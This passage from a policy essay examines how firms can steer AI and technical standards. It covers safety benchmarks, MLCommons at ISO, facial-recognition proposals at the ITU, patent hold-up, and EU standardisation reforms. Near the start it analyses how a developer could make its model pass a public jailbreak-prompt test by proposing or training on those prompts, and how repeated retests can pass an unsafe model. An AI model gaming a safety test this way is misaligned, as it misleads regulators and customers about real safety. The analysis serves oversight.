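With a 5% pass mark on the public set, A's model would pass and B's would fail, although B's is safer for customers. If attackers made 10,000 new attempts on each model, about 1,200 would succeed against A's and 800 against B's. The firms tie when exactly half the test prompts are fresh, and B comes out ahead when the share is higher.

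A need not have cheated. It may have proposed the kinds of attack that its engineers had spent years studying, which its model would naturally resist best. It could also have trained the model on the public set afterwards, as anyone else could. Nobody can tell from the results on the public set whether the model did well for one of these reasons or because it is safer.

The number of prompts also matters. With 1,000 fresh prompts per model, a gap between 12% and 8% would be about three times the typical sampling error, so B's model would clearly be safer. With 100 prompts, the gap would be smaller than the typical error. A firm in A's position could therefore accept fresh prompts but argue, on grounds of cost, for a small number of them.

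In the earlier smoke-alarm example, the firm with a patented chamber needed the committee to adopt one particular method. Firm A only needs the test to use the prompts that it knows, so it can agree to the method, the pass mark and even an independent laboratory.

### MLCommons and the international testing standards

MLCommons, a consortium that includes many AI firms, is already working in SC 42. It produces the MLPerf performance tests and the AILuminate safety benchmark. It reports that two ISO/IEC standards on testing AI, 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. It is also contributing to 42119-8, which covers what makes a good benchmark and how to assess the safety of generative AI, and to 42003, a guide to applying ISO/IEC 42001.

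The citations impose no duty, because an example in a standard is not a requirement, but an auditor who has to judge an unfamiliar test may find it easier to accept one that an ISO standard mentions. European texts could also repeat the citations. In their 2026 study *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge counted 82 AI standards that SC 42 had published or was developing in November 2025. About 20 of them overlapped with the European work programme.

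MLCommons probably has more to gain from 42119-8, since it is helping to write the criteria by which buyers may judge its own benchmarks and its competitors'. It also has experience that few others on the committee can match. For instance, it has had to work out how to keep a benchmark useful as models improve, and a committee without that knowledge might approve tests that soon stop measuring anything.

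MLCommons is open about its aim. It quotes the saying that "standards are made by those in the room" and invites outsiders to join its working groups or their national standards bodies. It also argues that open benchmarks let a start-up use the same tests as a large company without paying licence fees. Free access is an advantage over a patented or proprietary test, but it doesn't solve the problem in the invented example, which arose even though A's prompts were free to everyone. Whether a benchmark has that problem depends partly on how much of it the organisers keep private.

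Because of its membership, MLCommons has reason both to prefer tests that its members can pass and to keep its benchmarks credible. ISO standards cite it, which is evidence that it has access to the standards process. Evidence of steering would have to come from the benchmark prompts, for example if models from firms that helped write them did much worse on new prompts than other models did.

### Who runs the test, and with what

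Most providers of high-risk AI will assess their own systems, though systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data must go through stricter procedures. The provider knows the system best and can test it most cheaply, but it also controls the details the standard leaves open.

Suppose the chatbot clause calls for 200 prompts drawn at random from a large pool, and a model passes if it complies with at most 5% of them. A model that complies with 6% of the whole pool should fail, but it would pass by chance about 34% of the time. If the standard doesn't forbid retests, the provider can draw new prompts and try again, and the model has a 71% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. An official interpretation that retests are acceptable "after a technical fault" could decide whether the model passes, with no change to the text of the standard.

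An outside assessor would have less reason than the provider to repeat the test, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that auditors and authorities may have limited access and resources. Assessors with these limits would find it harder than the provider to judge whether the provider had chosen a suitable metric.

Firms that build on someone else's model have a problem getting information too. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the maker of a finished AI product has to help its users interpret the system and detect failures, which requires detailed knowledge of the underlying model. The Act doesn't oblige the model's developer to disclose enough information for this.

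A drafter could use this gap to favor a firm in two opposite ways. One is to require tests of a model's internal workings, which would be easy for a company that develops its own model and perhaps impossible for a competitor that rents one. The other is to require only tests from the outside, which would spare the developer scrutiny of those workings. Developers that also sell finished products might want either, depending on whether they worried more about rivals or regulators. Both possibilities are inferred, and there is no evidence that a firm has tried either.

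### Facial recognition at the ITU

A firm can also look for a standards body where few competitors will object. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported, citing leaked documents, that Chinese companies were proposing standards for facial recognition and video monitoring at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The companies included the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*. The ITU has 193 member states, and developing countries often adopt its standards as policy.

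Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* contrasts the ITU with the IETF, the IEEE and 3GPP, where European and North American firms play a large part. The Chinese companies' proposals to the ITU covered city and vehicle surveillance as well as biometric surveillance. *Cyber Week in Review* (2019), from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, described the companies' aim as opening new markets in the developing world.

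PYMNTS's *Leaked Documents Show UN Facial ID Tenets Framed By China* cites a Carnegie Endowment report which found that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries. Huawei alone supplied at least 50, while Japan's NEC, the largest supplier from outside China, supplied 14. PYMNTS argues that firms gain an advantage when standards match their own technology. If a standard describes equipment that a company has already installed in dozens of countries, the company avoids redesigning its equipment, while its competitors have to adapt theirs.

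These articles all draw on the same newspaper report, so they count as one piece of evidence. The report describes what the companies proposed and where. To prove that they steered a standard, we would also need to know what the ITU adopted and which alternatives its members passed over. Chinese companies' large share of contributions to the ITU's telecommunications arm makes the concern more plausible.

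The scope of a proposal may matter more than its technical details. A committee that writes a standard for recognising faces in the street has to assume that someone will use the technology there. Engineers can decide how sharp the image should be, but people who object to the practice itself have little opportunity to make their case. A firm that gets such a project started has already gained something, even if the committee rewrites all its technical proposals.

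The European Commission reportedly passed over ETSI for its requests for AI standards because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there, according to the Observatory.

### How far the comparison with telecoms holds

The best-documented cases of steering involved patents on chips and mobile phones. A phone has to send the same signal as the network it connects to, so its maker can't avoid a patent on that signal. But companies can meet a duty to manage risk in completely different ways, so if one firm patents its way of reviewing risks, others can review them differently. Switching costs little, so the patent owner has little scope for hold-up.

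Hennessy and Mügge describe the work of JTC 21 and SC 42 as mainly about concepts, operations, ethics and governance, so patents are less likely to matter there than at ETSI, where most of the 56 AI standards they found concerned telecoms, networks or cybersecurity. As far as they knew, none of the ETSI standards was due to become a harmonised standard for the AI Act. The Observatory's interviewees complained about definitions, drafting posts and delay, and its published account mentions no dispute over patents.

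But the absence of patent disputes does not prove much yet. Nokia's GPRS patent and Rambus's royalty demands came to light only years after the committees had made their choices, and the first harmonised AI standard dates from 2026. Patents could also matter more once the AI committees write exact test methods, or rules for systems that have to work together. If AI agents from different companies need a common way to prove their identity, for instance, the standard will be much more like a telecoms standard.

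Firms could gain similar power without patents by controlling test data, access to models or unpublished know-how. A company that maintains the only accepted set of private prompts could charge for every test. If switching sets meant recertifying every product, customers would pay more than the prompts were worth, as the alarm makers did for the smoke chamber. Ordinary patents are published and expire after about 20 years, but a secret prompt set can be renewed indefinitely. The ISO and IEC disclosure duty covers patents, so it wouldn't require a firm to reveal that it had already trained its model on the prompts it was proposing.

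There is good evidence that AI firms bring know-how to the committees, but much less evidence that they profit unfairly from it. No evidence on AI is as strong as Kang's finding about patents filed in the week before a 3GPP meeting. Kang could compare public filing dates and attendance lists. A similar study of AI would need data on when each firm first trained on a test set and who proposed that test set, and firms have little reason to publish either.

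### Weaker rules, costlier rules or better ones

People who distrust the developers' role fear that companies will weaken the rules, or that the leading companies will raise their rivals' costs by making compliance expensive.

*Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, summarises a study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, based on interviews with 23 European AI providers. The study estimated that harmonised standards would cost small and medium-sized firms at least about €200,000 a year, and larger companies much more. According to the study, about 35 standards were planned, and a firm needs an estimated six to 12 months to put one into practice.

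A large company can pay more than its small competitors and still have an advantage, because the cost is a smaller share of its sales. A cost of €200,000 is 10% of annual sales for a firm that sells €2 million a year, while ten times that amount is only 0.02% for a corporation with €10 billion in sales. The interviewed firms had a reason to estimate these costs high, since they would bear them, but even half the amount would put the small firm at a serious disadvantage.

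The study also criticised the dominance of large companies, often from outside Europe, on the committees. That dominance could let them raise rivals' costs, but it isn't evidence that they are trying to. Their known lobbying has mostly been for international texts, recommendations and fewer requirements instead. The evidence that they deliberately weaken standards is therefore better than the evidence that they deliberately make them burdensome, though much of it is anonymous.

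A standard could also have both effects without anyone planning it. Large firms might resist numerical limits, and the committee might then settle for records, reviews and procedures that everyone can accept. The standard would barely constrain the largest developers' products but would take up most of a small firm's compliance budget. The Commission's complaints about precision and the burden on small businesses fit this explanation, but they would also fit a committee that was inexperienced and short of time.

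Developers' participation has clear benefits. Lewis and colleagues point out that practitioners can make a standard technically correct, up to date and easier to put into practice. An official without their experience might well have required melanoma apps to be "99% accurate" and approved the one that never finds a cancer. Hennessy and Mügge add that standards are easier to update than laws, which matters when models change every few months.

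Some of the expertise is outside companies, however. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues work at universities, and the Commission has its own researchers. The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) describes a literature review in which the Commission's researchers identified key shortcomings of the benchmarks that developers and regulators rely on.

Expertise is also more useful for some choices than for others. An engineer can show that 200 prompts are too few to tell a 6% failure rate from a 5% one, and anyone can check the calculation, whatever the engineer's employer wants. But no calculation shows whether 5% is acceptable. Hennessy and Mügge likewise call the amount of bias that may remain in a system an ethical question beyond the technical expertise of standards bodies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, concluded that neither the Act nor its standards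 were likely to settle such questions.

Lawmakers may have wanted it that way. Hennessy and Mügge note that governments sometimes hand sensitive issues to standards bodies because the technical setting keeps those issues out of public view. But their research also suggests that the Commission hasn't left JTC 21 entirely to the companies, since it acknowledges taking an exceptionally active part in the working groups' discussions, especially on fundamental rights.

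## Which safeguards have worked

In most of the cases so far, courts and regulators stepped in only after manufacturers had built products to the disputed standard. Standards bodies and governments have also tried rules that apply while a committee is still working. Researchers have measured the effects of only a few of these rules, nearly all of them about patents. Support for the others comes from single episodes or from argument.

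### Naming a price before the vote

Even when members obey an ordinary disclosure rule, the committee doesn't learn what a patent will cost. VITA, a trade association that writes standards for modular computers used in military and industrial equipment, tried to fix this with a policy that the US Department of Justice reviewed in October 2006. Each company in a working group had to search in good faith for its own essential patents and applications, disclose them at set points in the drafting, and state the highest royalty and the most restrictive other terms it would ask for. A company that didn't disclose a patent it knew of had to license it free of charge.

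Under such a rule, the owner of the smoke-chamber patent can't wait until after the vote to ask for $5.00 an alarm. If it asks beforehand, the committee can choose the free chamber instead, and should do so at any price above $1, because the patented chamber is worth only $1 more. VITA barred members from negotiating or discussing prices at meetings, which reduced the risk of a buyers' cartel. The department said it did not intend to challenge the policy.

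Critics expected VITA's disclosure policy to slow work and lower the quality of standards. Jorge Contreras, a law professor, looked for these effects in *Technical Standards and Ex Ante Disclosure* (2013) and found no evidence that the policy had reduced the number of standards VITA started or adopted, taken up more of members' time or made the standards worse. This is the best measurement available for any of these remedies, but it is narrow. VITA is small, and its field has far fewer patents than mobile phones do. The study also tested mainly for harm, so it doesn't show that licences became cheaper.

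A policy of having patent owners state their maximum licensing terms probably has to be compulsory to work. In 2007 the IEEE began inviting them to do so, and very few did.

Patents have mattered little on the AI committees so far, so a rule on licence prices would change little there. A committee could apply the same idea to test material. Before it adopted a set of attack prompts, each contributor would state whether it had trained a model on them and what it would charge for later tests. Nobody appears to have tried this. A false statement about training would be harder to expose than a hidden patent, because there is no public register of training data to search.

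### The IEEE's 2015 policy

In February 2015 the IEEE tried to define a reasonable price for licensing patents used in its standards. Owners who promised to license their patents had to exclude from the price any value that came from the patent's inclusion in the standard, which is the part that hold-up adds. The policy also suggested basing royalties on the smallest product that used the invention. A 1% royalty is 5 cents on a $5 Wi-Fi chip but $10 on a $1,000 laptop containing the chip. Owners had to license companies at every stage of production, and they generally couldn't seek an injunction unless the user refused to take part in a court case over terms or to obey its outcome.

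Qualcomm, Ericsson, Nokia and InterDigital objected, and several large patent owners declined to make licensing promises on the new terms. The IEEE went on publishing Wi-Fi standards without those promises. The policy therefore protected manufacturers less than intended, because an owner that has made no promise isn't bound by the IEEE's definition of a reasonable price.

Researchers disagreed about the effects. Kirti Gupta and Georgios Effraimidis, who worked for Qualcomm, reported signs of harm, including more refusals to commit patents to Wi-Fi. The data company IPlytics found that activity, measured by technical contributions and new projects, had grown. Both could be right because a company that sells Wi-Fi chips can withhold its licensing promise and still send engineers to defend its products. Neither finding shows whether royalties fell or whether the standards got better or worse.

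In 2015 the US Justice Department said it had no plan to challenge the policy, but in 2020 it warned that the policy might discourage innovation. The IEEE revised the policy in 2022, making chip-based pricing optional and loosening the limits on injunctions. After seven years of argument, there was still no agreed measurement of the original rules' effects.

### One vote each, and names on the record

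Limiting each organisation to one vote removes much of the incentive to send thirty people to a committee. This rule coincided with the end of the deadlock in the IEEE's 802.20 group, but by then the IEEE had also replaced the group's officers and made members declare who was paying them. Nobody can tell which of the three measures worked, or whether all three were needed.

The rule also depends on what counts as one organisation. Corporate groups can join 3GPP through several subsidiaries, each with its own vote. In JTC 21 the voters are national delegations, so the rule would have to apply inside each country's committee. It would do little in the working groups, which don't count votes.

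Published affiliations are a better fit for JTC 21's working groups. They would let a convenor see that seven speakers from seven countries have the same employer and treat their comments as one company's opinion. The burden is light, since nobody has to leave the committee. The 802.20 declarations show that such a rule can reveal hidden sponsors, at least when it overrides confidentiality clauses and penalizes false statements. The declarations don't show whether knowing the sponsors changes a committee's decisions.

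### Balance rules

American standards bodies accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) have to balance the interests on their committees. For safety standards, no single interest category should normally make up more than a third of the voting members. But in the steel-conduit case, the companies lost in the expert panel and won at an open annual meeting, so a balance rule has to cover the final vote as well as the drafting.

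A one-third cap would greatly change the membership Corporate Europe Observatory found on JTC 21, where companies and consultancies supplied 78 of the 143 people. If the other 65 stayed, only 32 of the 78 could remain. Keeping all 78 would require 91 more people from elsewhere. The cap's effect would also depend on how the categories are defined. An employer that buys CV-screening software counts as a user and the software's developer as a producer, so a committee could meet the cap with a large majority of company staff, most of whom might want the same lenient test.

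European law requires standards bodies to encourage and facilitate participation by the four EU-funded organisations for small firms, consumers, the environment and workers, but it doesn't cap industry participation. According to CEN's annual report to the Commission for 2025, the four have access to every stage of a standard's development. They can also file a formal opinion on a draft, which the committee must consider and reply to. The three societal organisations have had this right since 2017, and Small Business Standards has had it since September 2024.

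CEN received 57 opinions in 2025, of which 38 were favourable, 15 were unfavourable and four were abstentions. These figures show how often the right to submit opinions was used, but judging its effect would require checking how many of the 15 unfavourable opinions led to a change in the draft. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the consumer organisation BEUC asked for further rights, including the right to chair technical committees.

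### Public money

The table divides each of the four organisations' average EU grant by the number of CEN groups it could take part in during 2025.

| Organisation | EU grant per year | CEN groups | Grant per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS (small firms) | €1.65 million | 212 | €7,800 |
| ANEC (consumers) | €1.37 million | 215 | €6,400 |
| ETUC (workers) | €366,000 | 58 | €6,300 |
| ECOS (environment) | €833,000 | 236 | €3,500 |

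The actual sums per group are probably lower, because the grants also cover work at other standards bodies. A few thousand euros pays for some travel and perhaps a week or two of an expert's time, which is enough to follow a draft and comment on it but not to write one.

Money also matters at national level, where the votes are cast. Bulgaria's best-known consumer organisation declined an invitation to join the national standards body because it lacked funds. In Britain, the standards body and the government support a network of 50 consumer representatives, and public money covers their travel. An Austrian law created a separate agency in 2023 to represent consumers and people with disabilities in standards work. CEN's report lists these arrangements but doesn't measure their effects. They do show that governments can fund independent experts without waiting for the EU.

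Funding can also bring in technical knowledge from sources other than companies. CEN and CENELEC let research projects send experts to committees, and two of the twelve projects that joined in 2025 work with JTC 21. The EU could test whether funding changes standards by paying for full-time drafters in some working groups and comparing their texts with those of similar groups without them. No published study has done this.

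### Reserving votes for national bodies

In February 2022 the European Commission proposed changing who decides on the standards it requests, mainly in response to company voting at ETSI. It complained that some multinationals had more votes there than the bodies representing whole countries' stakeholders. EUbusiness' *EU agrees upgrade for European standardisation system* (2022) reported a political deal that October, and the new rules applied from July 2023.

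Under the amended *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (European Parliament and Council, 2012), only representatives of national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a request for standards, whether to start the projects it needs, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. According to the European Commission (2023), the aim was balanced decision-making in which the EU countries' own bodies have a stronger role. Eurosmart, an association of digital-security companies, welcomed the plan to put national bodies "in the driving seat" in its *Feedback on the revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012 & the Standardisation Strategy*.

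The reform directly addressed company voting at ETSI. It changed much less at CEN and CENELEC, where national bodies already held the votes. The main change there is a second count of votes that leaves out some members, such as Britain's BSI. CEN reports that every request launched since the rules took effect has passed on both counts, so the second count hasn't yet changed an outcome.

For AI, the reform protects the final decision on a standard but not the drafting. A national body that votes on an AI standard takes its position from a committee in which companies may be the largest group, and Sweden's vote on OOXML showed how quickly a small national committee can change. When the amendment was under discussion, the environmental coalition ECOS supported better governance but said that under-represented groups still found it hard to participate effectively, especially at national level.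 CERRE (2023), a Brussels think tank, also noted that other countries lacked equivalent rules.

### The 2026 proposal

In October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2012 regulation. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) lists the problems that prompted the proposal, including rules that suit software badly and doubts about the legal status of harmonised standards. Adach works for OpenForum Europe, which campaigns for open-source software and expects its community to benefit.

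The proposed revision of the EU's standardisation regulation would require the European standards bodies to publish a list of all the stakeholders who took part in developing each standard, according to the Greek open-source organisation ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026). Campaigners on AI standards have wanted such a rule. Its usefulness would depend largely on what consultants have to disclose. If they need to give only their consultancy's name, the list would hide who their clients are, as the 802.20 voter lists did.

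EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the other main changes. Standards bodies would face clearer deadlines and stronger duties to ensure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. Standards written under EU law would be free to read. Companies could rely on interim documents while a full standard was in preparation. The Commission forecasts that the average standard would take four years instead of six.

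Shorter comment periods can work against wider participation, and they are hardest on groups such as a consumer organisation with one expert for several committees. Free access to standards reduces the income that national bodies earn from selling them. In a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), Small Business Standards (SBS) and two other small-business organisations warned that the cost of free access must not come out of the money that pays for their experts. They also feared that the new law would limit their role to standards that support EU legislation. SBS' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, welcomed the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation of small firms.

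These rules will probably come too late for the first AI standards. The European Parliament and the member states still have to examine the new regulation. The much narrower 2022 amendment took 17 months from proposal to application. At that pace, the new regulation would apply in March 2028, three months after the AI Act's requirements for uses such as recruitment take effect.

### Official review

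The European Commission used to rely on outside consultants to review standards before citing them, and drafts often reached the end of the process with faults that prevented citation. The Commission told the Ombudsman that its own staff now review AI standards, attend meetings and can point out problems earlier. The Commission's refusal of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that review can stop a text that many large firms wanted.

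Review works best where the law is precise, as it is on the definition of risk, and does little where the AI Act does not specify a figure. It also takes time, and CERRE's report documents delays and failures in citing finished standards after the crushed-stone ruling made the Commission more careful.

### Common specifications

If standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can write the technical rules itself. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows these common specifications if nobody accepts the Commission's request for a standard, or if the standards are late, fall short of the request or don't deal adequately with fundamental rights. The Commission must also conclude that no suitable standard is likely to be ready within a reasonable time. Providers that follow the specifications get the presumption of conformity, while others must show that their own solutions are at least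 equivalent.

Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, want the Commission to use this power on purpose for some subjects. They proposed two tracks, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would keep standards meant mainly to make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would preside over standards where people's interests conflict directly with the provider's, or where the protection they need is politically disputed. Yeung and Shaw put the AI Act's high-risk standards in the Commission's track. When JTC 21 was about to miss its August 2025 deadline, Yeung called the delay an opportunity for the Commission to step in.

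Their argument is strongest on questions that expertise can't settle, such as how much bias may remain in CV software. Officials who make that choice answer to elected governments and the European Parliament in a way that committee members don't. EU rules on access to documents would also apply to the Commission's drafts, and the Ombudsman could examine the procedure directly.

But companies can lobby the Commission too, and large ones have more money to do so than consumer groups. The developers' private workshops on the code of practice show that work outside the standards bodies can also favour them. The two tracks may also be hard to separate, because a standard for testing CV software contains both statistical method and judgements about fairness. Yeung and Shaw accept that someone still has to work out the criteria and procedures for choosing a track.

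The EU postponed the high-risk rules, and JTC 21 continued its work without the Commission taking over. The Commission treats common specifications as a fallback and sees the partnership with private standards bodies as a strength of the system. It told the Ombudsman that standardisation is a private, market-driven activity.

Having the Commission write specifications in place of a slow committee doesn't guarantee speed. In 2022 it adopted common specifications for products such as coloured contact lenses and skin fillers more than a year after the deadline in EU law. In its brief *Common Specifications*, Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, also raised an unresolved copyright question and the risk that specifications would diverge from international standards.

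It also warned against widening their use before the main reform. A separate bill would widen their use for several product laws, including those on machinery and batteries. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that the bill was still in negotiation in March 2026. According to ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ, the bill sets out a different procedure from the one in the October proposal.

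The case for common specifications on contested AI subjects depends on accountability, because no comparison yet shows that the Commission would write stricter or clearer tests than a committee.

### Moving to another forum

Any rule that binds a committee gives its members a reason to work somewhere else. Benjamin Chiao, Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole (2007), in *The Rules of Standard-Setting Organizations*, compared the rules of many standards bodies and found that bodies friendlier to technology owners asked them for fewer concessions. This is consistent with firms that have strong technology choosing the forum they prefer. It also suggests that a body acting alone can tighten its rules only so far before it loses work.

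Companies that use patented methods can leave an official standards body to escape hold-up, not just to avoid safeguards. In 2015 Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Netflix and others founded the Alliance for Open Media to develop a royalty-free video format, partly because of the royalties on the official one. However, a private consortium chooses its own members and has no duty to invite consumer groups.

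How easily a firm can leave depends on what the official body offers. Wi-Fi chip makers kept working at the IEEE after 2015 because there was only one Wi-Fi standard. VITA's members had similar reasons to stay. An AI company has less reason to accept strict rules for a standard on connecting agents to tools, since it can publish its own protocol and hope others adopt it, as Anthropic did.

The presumption of conformity gives firms that sell high-risk systems in Europe a reason to stay in JTC 21, even if they have to reveal who pays their consultants, because a private consortium can't offer it on its own authority. The October proposal could weaken that incentive by letting the Commission turn to standards organisations beyond CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Those organisations could know software better and work faster, but companies could also lobby over which one gets the work, and they would probably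 favour one where their own employees vote.
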